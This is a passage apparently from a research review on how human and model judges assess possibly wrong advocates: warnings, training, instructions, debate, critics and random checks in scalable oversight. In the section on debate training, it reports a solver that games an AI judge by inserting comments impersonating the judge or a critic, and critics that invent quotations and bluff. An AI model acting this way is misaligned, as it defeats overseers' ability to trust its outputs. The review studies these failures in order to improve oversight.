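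Other effects seem to reverse between human and model judges. When GPT-4 was the consultant, Michael and colleagues' human judges judged wrong answers correctly more often than right ones. JUPE's model judges showed the opposite pattern even without an explanation, rejecting 42% of wrong answers and accepting 77% of right ones. But the human judges knew that half the answers were wrong and could question an advocate that lied clumsily, while JUPE's judges had neither advantage. Carro and colleagues' study is a fairer comparison because people and a model judged the same kind of case. The people's confidence and the model's moved in opposite directions.

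Most of the other experiments did not test human judges on the same items. Kenton et al. and Tu et al. used only models as judges, and Hwang et al.'s human annotators only checked that the faulty solutions were suitable. Suttle and Lillis compared the models' decisions with human experts' ratings of the arguments, but rating an argument is a different task from deciding a case.

Cai and colleagues had four people rate the coherence of explanations for 60 JUPE items. On average, they gave the plausible explanations about 4.5 out of 5 and the empty and mismatched ones 1.9. People therefore notice the quality that seems to sway the models, but the study didn't ask these raters to accept or reject an answer with and without its explanation. A human version of the test would have to report results separately by subject area, since few people can read a medical scan but almost anyone can check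 a claim against a chart.

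## Trials of warnings, instructions and training

The easiest remedies for credulity change the judge rather than the evidence. An overseer can warn the judge that the advocate may be wrong, tell the judge how to decide, or train the judge beforehand. None of these adds facts about the claim, so the judge can improve only by making better use of the information it already has. If it doesn't, a warning can at most make it distrust the advocate indiscriminately.

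### Making people suspicious

Levine recalls in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that his 1990 experiment with McCornack began as a test of whether a warning would make people more accurate. Suspicion reduced truth bias but did not remove it. Kim and Levine returned to the question in 2011, inducing three levels of suspicion among 91 people who watched recorded interviews in which the speakers denied cheating.

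McCornack and Levine proposed in 1990 that moderately suspicious judges should be the most accurate. The alternative prediction was that suspicion makes judges more accurate about lies but less accurate about truths. When the two predictions were compared, the results fitted the alternative better. Levine reports that the gains and losses average out, so the criterion (c) rises and discriminability (d′) hardly changes.

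Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, list three studies in which suspicion had little or no effect on accuracy, and one in which it made experts, but not novices, less accurate. They suggest that some studies found no effect because they did not analyse truths and lies separately, so opposite effects on the two cancelled out.

These experiments may also understate what a first warning can do, because the participants already knew they had to judge honesty. Levine's favourite example of people with no such prompt is the psychology experiment in which an assistant poses as a fellow participant. Real participants almost never suspect the assistant, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero. A warning would at least make them consider whether someone was lying, though it would not tell them which of the other people in the room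 was the impostor.

### The dispute over distrust

Stel and colleagues claimed that distrust makes people worse at telling liars from honest speakers. They reasoned that distrustful people think more deliberately and so rely more on conscious but mistaken beliefs about how liars behave, such as the belief that liars avoid eye contact.

To induce distrust without mentioning it, they had one group squint while watching videos and another group open their eyes wide. In a pilot with 24 people, squinting had lowered people's trust in photographed strangers. In the first experiment, 93 students watched eight people under interrogation deny stealing $100, which half of them had stolen. The students rated how deceitful each person seemed, from 1 to 7:

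| Group | Average rating of honest speakers | Average rating of liars |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes wide open | 3.27 | 4.22 |
| Squinting | 4.15 | 3.27 |

The wide-eyed group could tell liars from honest speakers, but the squinting group rated the honest speakers as more deceitful. A second experiment used silent videos and added a control group with no eye instructions. The squinting group's ratings were again reversed (5.31 for honest speakers against 3.19 for liars), while the other groups showed no clear difference. These ratings don't provide acceptance rates, but a reversal would correspond to a negative d′.

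Levine agrees that distrust makes people worse at recognising honest speakers but doubts that it pushes their accuracy below chance. In hundreds of results, people score slightly above chance, whereas the squinting groups scored one and two standard deviations below it. He also objects to the explanation that these groups relied on signs such as blinking and smiling, because most of those signs are useless as clues to lying and relying on them should produce guesses, not consistent errors. Levine thinks the speakers may have been unusual, since some honest people seem shifty and some liars seem sincere.

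In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) reply that Levine relies on studies of suspicion, which is uncertainty about someone's motives, whereas distrust is an expectation that the motives are bad. Everyone in their experiments was somewhat suspicious, and only the squinting group was also supposed to be distrustful. They add that one of the mistaken beliefs is misleading because people think liars move their hands more, when liars tend to move them less. Hand movements were mentioned by 27.8% of participants.

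Levine has the better case on the size of the effect. The second experiment spread 54 students over six conditions, about nine in each, and each student rated one speaker from a set of only four videos. The first experiment also has a problem that neither side raises in this exchange. On average, across honest speakers and liars, the squinting group rated people as no more deceitful than the wide-eyed group did (3.71 against 3.75), so it isn't clear that squinting made them distrustful. Unusual speakers do not fully explain that experiment's result, because both groups watched the same eight videos.

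Levine expects deliberate thought to do little for people who watch a stranger without any context, and to help more as the content of a message becomes easier to compare with known facts. This is the more useful part of the exchange for a judge of expert argument. He advises being suspicious selectively and focusing on what the speaker says.

### Training people to recognise misinformation

Psychologists have tried to teach people to resist misinformation by first exposing them to a weak dose of it, a method called inoculation. The best-known example is *Bad News*, a free online game that more than a million people have played. Players build a following by spreading misinformation and learn six techniques for doing so, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonation. In early evaluations, people rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing, and the game's developers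 took this as evidence that it worked.

Players of inoculation games might rate fake headlines as less reliable because they have become better at telling true from false, or because they have become suspicious of all news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the existing data to separate these explanations. Participants had rated headlines on a scale, and each point on the scale can serve as a cutoff for "accepted". Plotting the share of true headlines accepted against the share of false ones at every cutoff gives a curve. A person who becomes more cautious moves along the same curve, while a person who becomes better at telling true from false gets a curve further from the diagonal line of pure guessing.

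In nearly every case, the Bad News game made people more cautious without improving discrimination. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham report in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* that players' caution rose by 0.47, 0.87 and 1.40 standard deviations in three experiments from 2020 and 2021 that had control groups. Players' discrimination rose by 0.09, 0.20 and 0.12 standard deviations, and none of these gains was statistically significant. In one of the experiments the control group also became more cautious, by 0.55, so rating headlines twice can alone make people warier.

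There were two exceptions, and Seabrooke and colleagues find a weakness in each. In the first evaluation of the game, the true headlines were so famous that people rated them near the top of the scale before playing, so caution could do little to lower belief in them. In a 2023 study of 1,002 people in India, discrimination between true and false headlines rose by 0.45 standard deviations, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, and the second set may have been easier.

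Seabrooke and colleagues tested this by giving the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality and swapping the order of the two sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination or caution. Among the people who saw the headlines in the original order, caution rose but discrimination did not. The sample was large enough to reliably detect a gain of 0.3 standard deviations, but could have missed a smaller one. Each set also contained only two true headlines, too few to measure belief in true news well.

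The latest meta-analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. It pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, covering both games and short videos, and found that inoculation consistently improved discrimination without making people more sceptical or more credulous overall.

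This is a much larger body of data, with a published plan, data and code. But the psychologist Tom Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of being false, adding more of them does not help. Stafford still moved somewhat towards thinking that inoculation works. He also mentions a 2024 study by an independent team, Hoes and colleagues, which found more scepticism but no improvement in telling true from false. Seabrooke and colleagues list a 2023 experiment with 353 Canadian students that found the same.

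Part of the disagreement may come from what the training includes. Leder and colleagues (2024) added exercises in which players judged items and learned whether they were right. In their largest experiment, players who got this feedback improved slightly at telling true from false (by 0.06 standard deviations), while those who only played the game did not. In another experiment, this ability rose by 0.19 and caution fell by 0.10. These gains are small, but greater suspicion alone would not produce them.

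So training of this kind may raise d′ a little, at least on headlines that use the techniques it teaches. Its focus on those techniques limits its usefulness when the advocate is a competent expert. In the accident example, the expert who leaves out the page on the brakes uses no emotional language or conspiracy theory.

### A video about generative AI

News outlets often warn people about AI-generated falsehoods, and these warnings could affect how people read everything else. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an online sample of 897 Canadian adults. One group watched a two-minute video about making political disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, which used a fake story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes as its example. A second group watched a video about making art with the same tools, and a third watched no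 video.

Everyone then saw eight news items, each a headline with a picture, and said whether the event had happened. Four were genuine and four were AI-generated fakes. People who had watched the disinformation video were more likely to say "no" than those who had watched nothing. Their odds of saying "no" were 1.16 times as high, a difference of roughly four percentage points in how often they said it. The increase was about the same for genuine and fake news.

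People in every group were poor at telling genuine items from fakes. The results imply that, across the whole sample, they accepted about 48% of the genuine items and 44% of the fakes. Average d′ was 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the disinformation video. The corresponding values of c, where higher means a stronger tendency to reject, were 0.07 and 0.22, but the difference in c between the groups was not statistically significant. There is modest evidence that the warning made people more doubtful, and no evidence that it helped them tell genuine items from fakes.

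The art video's effect fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ clearly from either. After the disinformation video, most viewers wrote that they felt scared and no longer knew what to believe.

An improvement was unlikely because the video contained no advice on how to spot a fake, and the researchers had used a pretest to avoid items that nearly everyone would get right or wrong. A warning might help more where people have usable evidence and are ignoring it. However, many public warnings about AI also come without advice, so the test was realistic in that respect.

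### Five instructions for model judges

An overseer can instruct a model judge more easily than a newspaper reader, because the overseer writes the model's prompt. Barkett and colleagues used prompts that mentioned possible deception, which often changed how many reviews a model accepted but did not consistently improve its discernment. Cai and colleagues tested whether five one-sentence instructions would make ten of the judges in JUPE less swayed by plausible explanations.

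The instructions told the judge to:

- be conservative in accepting the answer
- work out its own answer before checking the one given
- bear in mind that the explanation might bias it
- bear in mind that the explanation might be persuasive
- summarise the explanation before judging

The table gives averages over the ten judges. All rows but the first are for answers with a persuasive explanation attached.

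| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 77.5% | 59.8% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Explanation, no instruction | 88.7% | 75.6% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| Be conservative | 85.7% | 69.6% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Answer first | 86.7% | 72.5% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| May bias you | 88.3% | 74.7% | 0.53 | −0.93 |
| May be persuasive | 88.8% | 74.8% | 0.55 | −0.94 |
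| Summarise first | 88.2% | 75.8% | 0.49 | −0.94 |

The first two instructions had the largest effects, but both were small. Telling the judges to be conservative reversed a little over a third of the increase in acceptance of wrong answers. Acceptance of right answers also fell by three points, and any change in d′ was within sampling error. Results were similar when the explanation was the step-by-step reasoning behind the answer.

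The two best instructions both lowered acceptance of right answers compared with explanations without an instruction. The paper's main text gives a more favorable impression because it uses two different baselines. It reports that the instructions raised rejection of wrong answers by 25% and 13%, compared with explanations without an instruction, and raised acceptance of right answers by 11% and 12%, compared with no explanation at all.

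The effect also varied widely between judges. Two of Google's small open models, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, account for about three-quarters of the average gain from the conservative instruction. The 12B model's acceptance of wrong answers fell from 74.2% to 51.5%, but its acceptance of right answers also fell, from 90.2% to 75.2%. Its d′ was 0.64 both before and after, so the change was almost purely a criterion shift. For the other eight judges, acceptance of wrong answers fell by only two points on average, and for two of them it rose slightly.

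Asking for a summary had no effect on average because its effects on different judges cancelled out. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points and raised Gemma 3-12B's by 10. Adopting this instruction because it worked on one model could easily make another model worse.

"Answer first" sounds like the most promising of the five, since it gives the judge its own answer to compare with the advocate's. It seems to have helped Gemini 3 Flash, whose acceptance of wrong answers fell from 69.2% to 62.6% while its acceptance of right answers fell only slightly. With Gemma 3-4B, acceptance of wrong and right answers each fell by about ten points.

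The test may have understated this instruction's effect. The prompt told the judges to output only a letter, and the researchers had set reasoning to the lowest available level, so most judges had little opportunity to work anything out. The ten judges also excluded the strongest in the study, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. A capable judge that writes out its own solution before seeing the advocate's could do better than these figures suggest.

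### Training a model to resist and to accept

Instructions don't change the model itself, but training could in principle change how it weighs arguments. The danger is that a model trained to resist false arguments will resist every argument. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal found that training a model only to resist persuasion, or only to accept it, harmed its performance on the other goal.

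Their alternative trains a model on conversations in which another model tries to change its answer, sometimes correcting a mistake and sometimes introducing one. The training rewards the model for changing its answer in the first case and for keeping it in the second. The trained models resisted misinformation better, were less likely to drop an answer when challenged, and did best overall on a test that mixed good and bad persuasion.

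This is the right kind of target, because a model can't meet it just by resisting persuasion more. But the approach is limited in a consultancy. It needs questions with known answers, so that the trainer can tell good persuasion from bad, and the study used questions that a model often knows something about. A judge that has learned when to trust its own knowledge may gain little when an expert describes a document the judge has never seen.

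### When a stricter criterion is worth having

Most of these remedies moved c far more than d′. That can still be worthwhile, depending on how harmful the two errors are and how often the advocate is right. Suppose a warning lowers acceptance of false claims by ΔF and acceptance of true claims by ΔH. Let t be the share of claims that are true, A the cost of accepting a false claim and R the cost of rejecting a true one. The warning does more good than harm when

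A/R > [t / (1 − t)] × (ΔH / ΔF)

JUPE's conservative instruction lowered acceptance of wrong answers by six points and of right answers by three, so ΔH/ΔF was about 0.5. The ratio was about 1 for the suspicious judges in Kim and Levine's experiment, whose accuracy fell about as much on truths as it rose on lies. The table shows how many times worse a false acceptance must be than a false rejection before each warning is worth giving.

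| Share of claims that are true | JUPE's conservative instruction | Suspicion with equal gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 9 |
| 98% | 24.5 | 49 |

JUPE's instruction achieved a better ratio of false claims rejected to true claims rejected, even though d′ hardly changed, because the judges started out so credulous. A judge that accepts nearly everything has a threshold well below most true claims, so raising it a little rejects more false claims than true ones. As the threshold nears the midpoint between the two kinds of claim, the ratio for each further increase approaches one to one, and beyond the midpoint each increase rejects more true claims than false ones. The first warning to a very credulous judge is therefore the most useful, and repeating it more forcefully soon stops being worthwhile. People in lie-detection experiments start near the midpoint,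 so they have little to gain from more suspicion.

The harm from rejection also varies by setting. If a rejected claim goes to someone who can check it, R is only the effort of checking, and a strict criterion may be sensible even when most claims are true. If rejection means a patient goes without a useful treatment, R could be as large as A.

An overseer who wants only a criterion shift may not need a warning. If the judge's verdicts include a confidence level, the overseer can require more confidence before acting. With JUPE's four verdicts, for example, the overseer could act on "definitely correct" and send "probably correct" for checking. This gives more control than an instruction whose effect varied from 23 points in one model to nothing in another.

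### Why a warning wears off

Truth-default theory and Street's account both predict that the effect of a warning will fade if the claims that follow it mostly turn out to be true. The experiments described here do not show how quickly this happens, because they tested people soon after the warning or training.

A warning could lose its effect quickly even on a perfectly reasonable judge. Suppose a warning convinces the judge that an advocate is right only half the time, and the judge gives it as much weight as learning whether ten claims were true. The advocate is actually right 90% of the time. After the judge learns that nine of the next ten claims were true, its estimate rises to 14 out of 20, or 70%. After 40 claims, 36 of them true, the estimate is 41 out of 50, or 82%.

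If the judge has a d′ of 1, considers both errors equally bad and always uses the best criterion for its current estimate, it will accept 31% of false claims just after the warning, 64% after ten claims and 85% after 40. The judge is correct to become less strict, because the warning understated how often the advocate is right. But if the warning was meant to catch a rare and very harmful falsehood, it will have lost most of its effect by the time that falsehood arrives.

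The fading is less reasonable when the judge misses some errors. Suppose an advocate is wrong 30% of the time and the judge catches only a third of those errors. If the judge counts every other claim as true, the advocate will seem to be right 90% of the time, and the warning will fade just as fast as in the calculation. This is probably the more realistic case for an overseer who never reads the document.

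An overseer could keep the judge's trust in the advocate from rising too far by mixing in some claims that it knows to be false and telling the judge afterwards which ones they were. This might also improve the judge's discernment, as feedback seems to have done for some players of *Bad News*, if the planted falsehoods resemble the ones the advocate would tell.

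## Trials of questioning, outside evidence and a second advocate

Good questioning, outside evidence or an opposing advocate, unlike a warning, can give the judge new facts, which might help the judge tell true claims from false ones.

### Questioning with evidence in reserve

In strategic use of evidence, a technique from police psychology, the interviewer asks a suspect for a full account, then asks about details that the evidence bears on, and reveals the evidence only at the end. Showing the evidence first would let a guilty suspect build a story around it. When the interviewer holds it back, innocent suspects usually mention the relevant facts, while guilty ones often leave them out or deny them.

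Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested the technique in 2006 with 82 police trainees, each of whom interviewed one person who was guilty or innocent of a staged theft. Trainees who had learned the technique were right 85.4% of the time, and the others were right 56.1% of the time. If errors were equally common for guilty and innocent suspects, discriminability (d′) was about 2.1 with the training and 0.3 without it.

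That result is probably near the top of the range. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) put human accuracy at around 70% when people use structured methods such as strategic use of evidence.

The questioner needs some independent evidence, and the speaker must not know what it is. In the accident example, a reviewer who had a mechanic's report could ask the expert what the inquiry found about the brakes before mentioning the report. A contradiction would be informative whether the expert was lying or had misread a table. But a reviewer with no independent evidence can't use this method, and a capable model might guess what evidence the reviewer has.

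Timothy Levine and colleagues reported in 2014 that expert questioning can also work without prepared evidence. An experienced interviewer questioned 33 people who'd had a chance to cheat in a trivia game, and correctly judged whether each had cheated. In a second experiment, five other experts conducted 89 interviews and judged correctly in 97.8% of them.

Students who only watched the recordings also did well, with 79.1% accuracy in the first experiment (136 students) and 93.6% in the second (34 students). They had no special skill, so the questions must have drawn out information that anyone could use. The expert questioners, however, knew how the game worked and what cheating in it would involve. A reviewer who has never seen the inquiry is less able to tell which answers would be revealing, and questioning cannot draw a confession from an expert who has sincerely misread it.

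### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied people who knew little about the subject and were aware that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. An early OpenAI model had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants gave their own answer, talked with the model and answered again. Half first read arguments that a model had written for both answers.

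Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversation, but anyone who adopted the model's original answers would have scored 75%. People who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, those who read both arguments were clearly more accurate, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. If the two groups did equally well when the model was right, the overall difference of 4 points implies a gain of about 16 points on the quarter of questions it got wrong.

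Some of that gain may have come from general caution. The conversation multiplied the odds that people gave to the model's answer by about five on average without the arguments, and by about three with them. This reduction was not clearly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Still, blanket distrust would have made people less accurate when the model was right, and Recchia and colleagues saw no matching loss.

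The researchers also read the 72 conversations after which people were right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer this time. Ordinary questioning can therefore expose errors, but it works best on an inconsistent model. A questioner would find much less to catch in a model that held a coherent false belief or deceived competently.

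### Research after seeing the answer

The second study let people look for outside evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked on 48 questions in similar fields. For each question, they read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate that GPT-4 wrote.

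The list of suggested questions did not help. People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, and neither group did better than they would have by simply accepting GPT-4's answers. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to help a non-expert.

Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group paid $15 for each correct answer. The participants showed some discernment, because their probabilities moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any one of GPT-4's claims made people trust its conclusion, which is a form of confirmation bias.

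A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58.3%. The group is too small to show that seeing the answer first does harm, but its results suggest an experiment that would be easy to run, in which people research the question before reading the advocate's answer.

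### When an alarm accuses the speaker

Unlike a general warning, an automatic lie detector could give people a reason to doubt one statement more than another. Loconte and colleagues tested whether people would use one. Each of the 373 participants judged ten written accounts, half of them deceptive, of events such as car accidents. Each account came with a verdict and a confidence level from a fictitious AI detector, which was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

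People resisted the detector's "deceptive" verdicts more than its "truthful" ones. On a 100-point scale from lie to truth, they rated statements 19.4 points more truthful than the detector did when it classified them as deceptive, but only 5.3 points less truthful when it classified them as truthful. They also departed further from "deceptive" verdicts when the detector's confidence was higher. Some of this is expected, because an extreme score leaves more room to move back towards the middle, but departures from "truthful" verdicts did not grow with confidence in the same way.

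The researchers measured discernment as the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen lie. This was 0.90 for the accurate detector alone and 0.76 for people using it. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, these correspond to d′ values of about 1.8 and 1.0. People using the poor detector had a d′ of about 0.25, much like people in ordinary lie-detection experiments. An accurate detector therefore seems to help people considerably, but they still do much worse than the detector alone.

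Loconte and colleagues link the resistance with people's overconfidence in their own judgement, the truth default and the social consequences of calling someone a liar. An alarm worded only as "this claim may be wrong" might meet less resistance, since it would not involve accusing anyone of lying, but they did not test one.

### Why a second advocate helps

As disclosure theory suggests, an opponent can supply evidence that a lone advocate leaves out. The opponent also gives the judge a reason to doubt a particular claim. In the accident example, the judge can learn where to look from an objection such as "the inquiry did not clear the brakes, see this page", but not from knowing the expert's motive.

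Human judges have been more accurate in debates than in assigned consultancies, but debates differ from consultancies in several ways. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested some of these differences separately in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using 433 questions about stories that the judge could not see. The advocates were small Llama 3 models. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

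| Procedure | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the two verdicts then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Two advocates who can respond to each other | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate. Refutation could have added at most the other two, and those may come from differences in how the researchers trained debaters and consultants. Judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply, as after two-turn debates.

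Signal detection theory predicts a gain of about this size when a second advocate gives the judge another claim to compare, even if the judge assesses each argument no better than before. An unbiased judge who is right about 68% of single claims has a d′ of about 0.94. If that judge instead compares a true claim with a false one, and the two impressions are independent, accuracy should be about 75%.

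Having an opponent mattered more during training. As Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story and the judge became four points more accurate. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge came to quote less and repeat themselves, and the judge became no more accurate. Their success also carried over less well to another model, so they had probably learned the first judge's particular weaknesses.

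### When the critic is no better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* adds a second voice without forcing an advocate to defend each answer. A proposer answers a programming or logic problem, and a critic may agree or disagree. The judge can see the whole problem, so the critic contributes by checking the answer rather than by revealing hidden evidence.

Elasky and colleagues tried five pairs of models. In each pair, a stronger model served as proposer and critic and a weaker one as judge. For three pairs, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, the critic reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with open consultancy, while rejection of right answers stayed about the same. If the judges had only become stricter, they would have rejected more right answers too, so they had become better at telling right answers from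 wrong ones.

The critic made no clear difference for the other two pairs, in which it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less themselves when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of those from consultancies, but in only 16% to 31% of those from debates. In debates, it tended to summarise the critic's view as testimony instead of testing it.

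Both problems occurred in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge. That is slightly at odds with their earlier finding that judges' raw ability did not predict which pairs would benefit.

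Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of rebuttal changed few verdicts, so an overseer who wants a single verdict can probably stop after one critique. Using two independent consultants instead of one still did worse than debate on the programming problems, since the second consultant added more advocacy without checking the first.

Weak judges may need a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. This procedure was 6.3% better than debate on average for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger judges. Cooperation is risky if both models share an error, because the judge then sees no objection.

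Carro and colleagues also found that debate affected model judges unevenly. When no belief had been planted, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Critics that learn to exploit the judge

Rewarding a critic whenever the judge rejects an answer gives the critic an incentive to attack correct answers too. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models to debate mathematics problems before a weaker model judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers in that work became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A judge who believes such objections is still credulous, but towards the critic instead of the proposer.

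Kenton and colleagues' experiment compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge's approval is the reward. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved mathematics problems, and the weaker Flash Lite judged the solutions. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic, and its reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

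Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the link between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy did not collapse after its peak.

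The peak was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more in practice, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

This result depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict it.

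Instructions to be honest did not restrain the critic either. It was told to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, but late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations and often won with them. Letting the solver reply then helped, even though rebuttals had added nothing with the stronger judge. Replies may be worth including mainly when the judge is weak or the critic has learned to bluff.

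Kenton and colleagues suggest that this experiment looks better than Wells and colleagues' because the earlier team's model could already solve most of its problems before training, whereas their own still had much to learn. This is plausible, but the two teams also used different models and training methods. Both worked on mathematics, where a judge can redo at least some of the steps.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit without training. Accuracy fell when the researchers picked a lone proposer's most convincing answer from up to 20 attempts, but a round of criticism removed this effect. They used only ten programming questions, so the evidence is weak.

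### Random checks on a lone advocate

Often there is no second advocate. Zhang and colleagues work out when a person could safely accept one model's claim by checking small parts of it. They borrow from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. The person accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails.

In one example, a model says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as two of Lee's sessions not overlapping, and checks randomly chosen ones against fixed records. If there are J requirements, a schedule with a conflict has at least a 1/J chance of failing each random check, however persuasive the model is.

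Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q)

and the limits for successive checks multiply. For a true claim, every check must go right, so if the model answers adequately with a probability of at least a, the claim survives n checks with a probability of at least (ac)ⁿ.

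If there are 100 requirements and a person performs 90% of checks correctly, keeping false acceptance below 5% takes 332 checks, and the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims is practically zero. If the person performs 99.9% of checks correctly and the model always answers adequately, 299 checks are enough and the guaranteed rate rises to about 74%. Both cases take more checks than going through the whole list once.

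Random checks are much more useful when each one can catch most errors. A known test for the product of two large matrices catches a wrong result at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, five such tests accept at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones. Redoing the whole multiplication by hand accepts 6.2% of false claims and 93.8% of true ones, because a person can make mistakes in a long calculation. These figures depend on assumed rates of human error.

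The theory also requires that the claim can be broken into a complete list of checkable parts, and that the advocate can't alter the records. The claim "The inquiry blames the driver" has no such list. A reviewer could ask for random pages of the inquiry, but if one page in 200 contains the evidence on the brakes, each draw has a 0.5% chance of finding it. The reviewer can also follow up suspicious answers, as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random.

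Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations, with no human participants, in which one model defended an answer and another questioned it. They used 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 513 harder multiple-choice questions (Humanity's Last Exam). The table shows how often the questioner accepted the other model's first answer unchanged.

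| Questions | Advocate and judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% | 1.5 |
| Graduate-level science | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2% | 4.4% | 1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% | −0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% | 1.0 |

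On the science questions, when few wrong answers were accepted, a third to nearly half of the right ones were rejected. On the harder questions, Haiku still rejected most answers but could no longer tell right from wrong. A judge can therefore ask sceptical questions and reject many answers without providing any useful oversight.

When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong science answer on purpose, Haiku accepted it 6.1% of the time, or 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model. Haiku accepted 14.9% of the wrong answers Sonnet gave without being told to, though that is only seven cases. None of these simulations tests the theory's guarantees, because the questioner chose its own questions and followed no fixed rule for accepting answers.

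### Costs and effects on true claims

The remedies differ in how much work they take and what they require of the judge. No experiment has compared all of them on the same claims, so the table lists their requirements and side effects but not how much they help.

| Remedy | Main cost | What the judge must be able to check | Effect on true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding evidence | Finding independent evidence and training the questioner | The account against that evidence | Probably favourable, but an honest expert who missed the evidence may look dishonest |
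| Research after seeing the answer | About 20 minutes per question | Outside sources | More confidence in true claims, but also in false ones |
| Alarm about a particular statement | Building an accurate detector | Nothing, if the judge trusts the alarm | Depends on how often the alarm is false |
| Arguments for both answers | One extra argument | Which argument has better support | No clear loss in Recchia and colleagues' study |
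| One critique from a capable model | One extra message | The particular objection | Little change where the critic helped |
| Training with a critic | More training and a carefully limited critic | Whether objections are genuine | A critic that bluffs can get true claims rejected |
| Random checks | Many checks, unless each catches most errors | Every part of the claim, against fixed records | Each check adds a chance of wrongful rejection |

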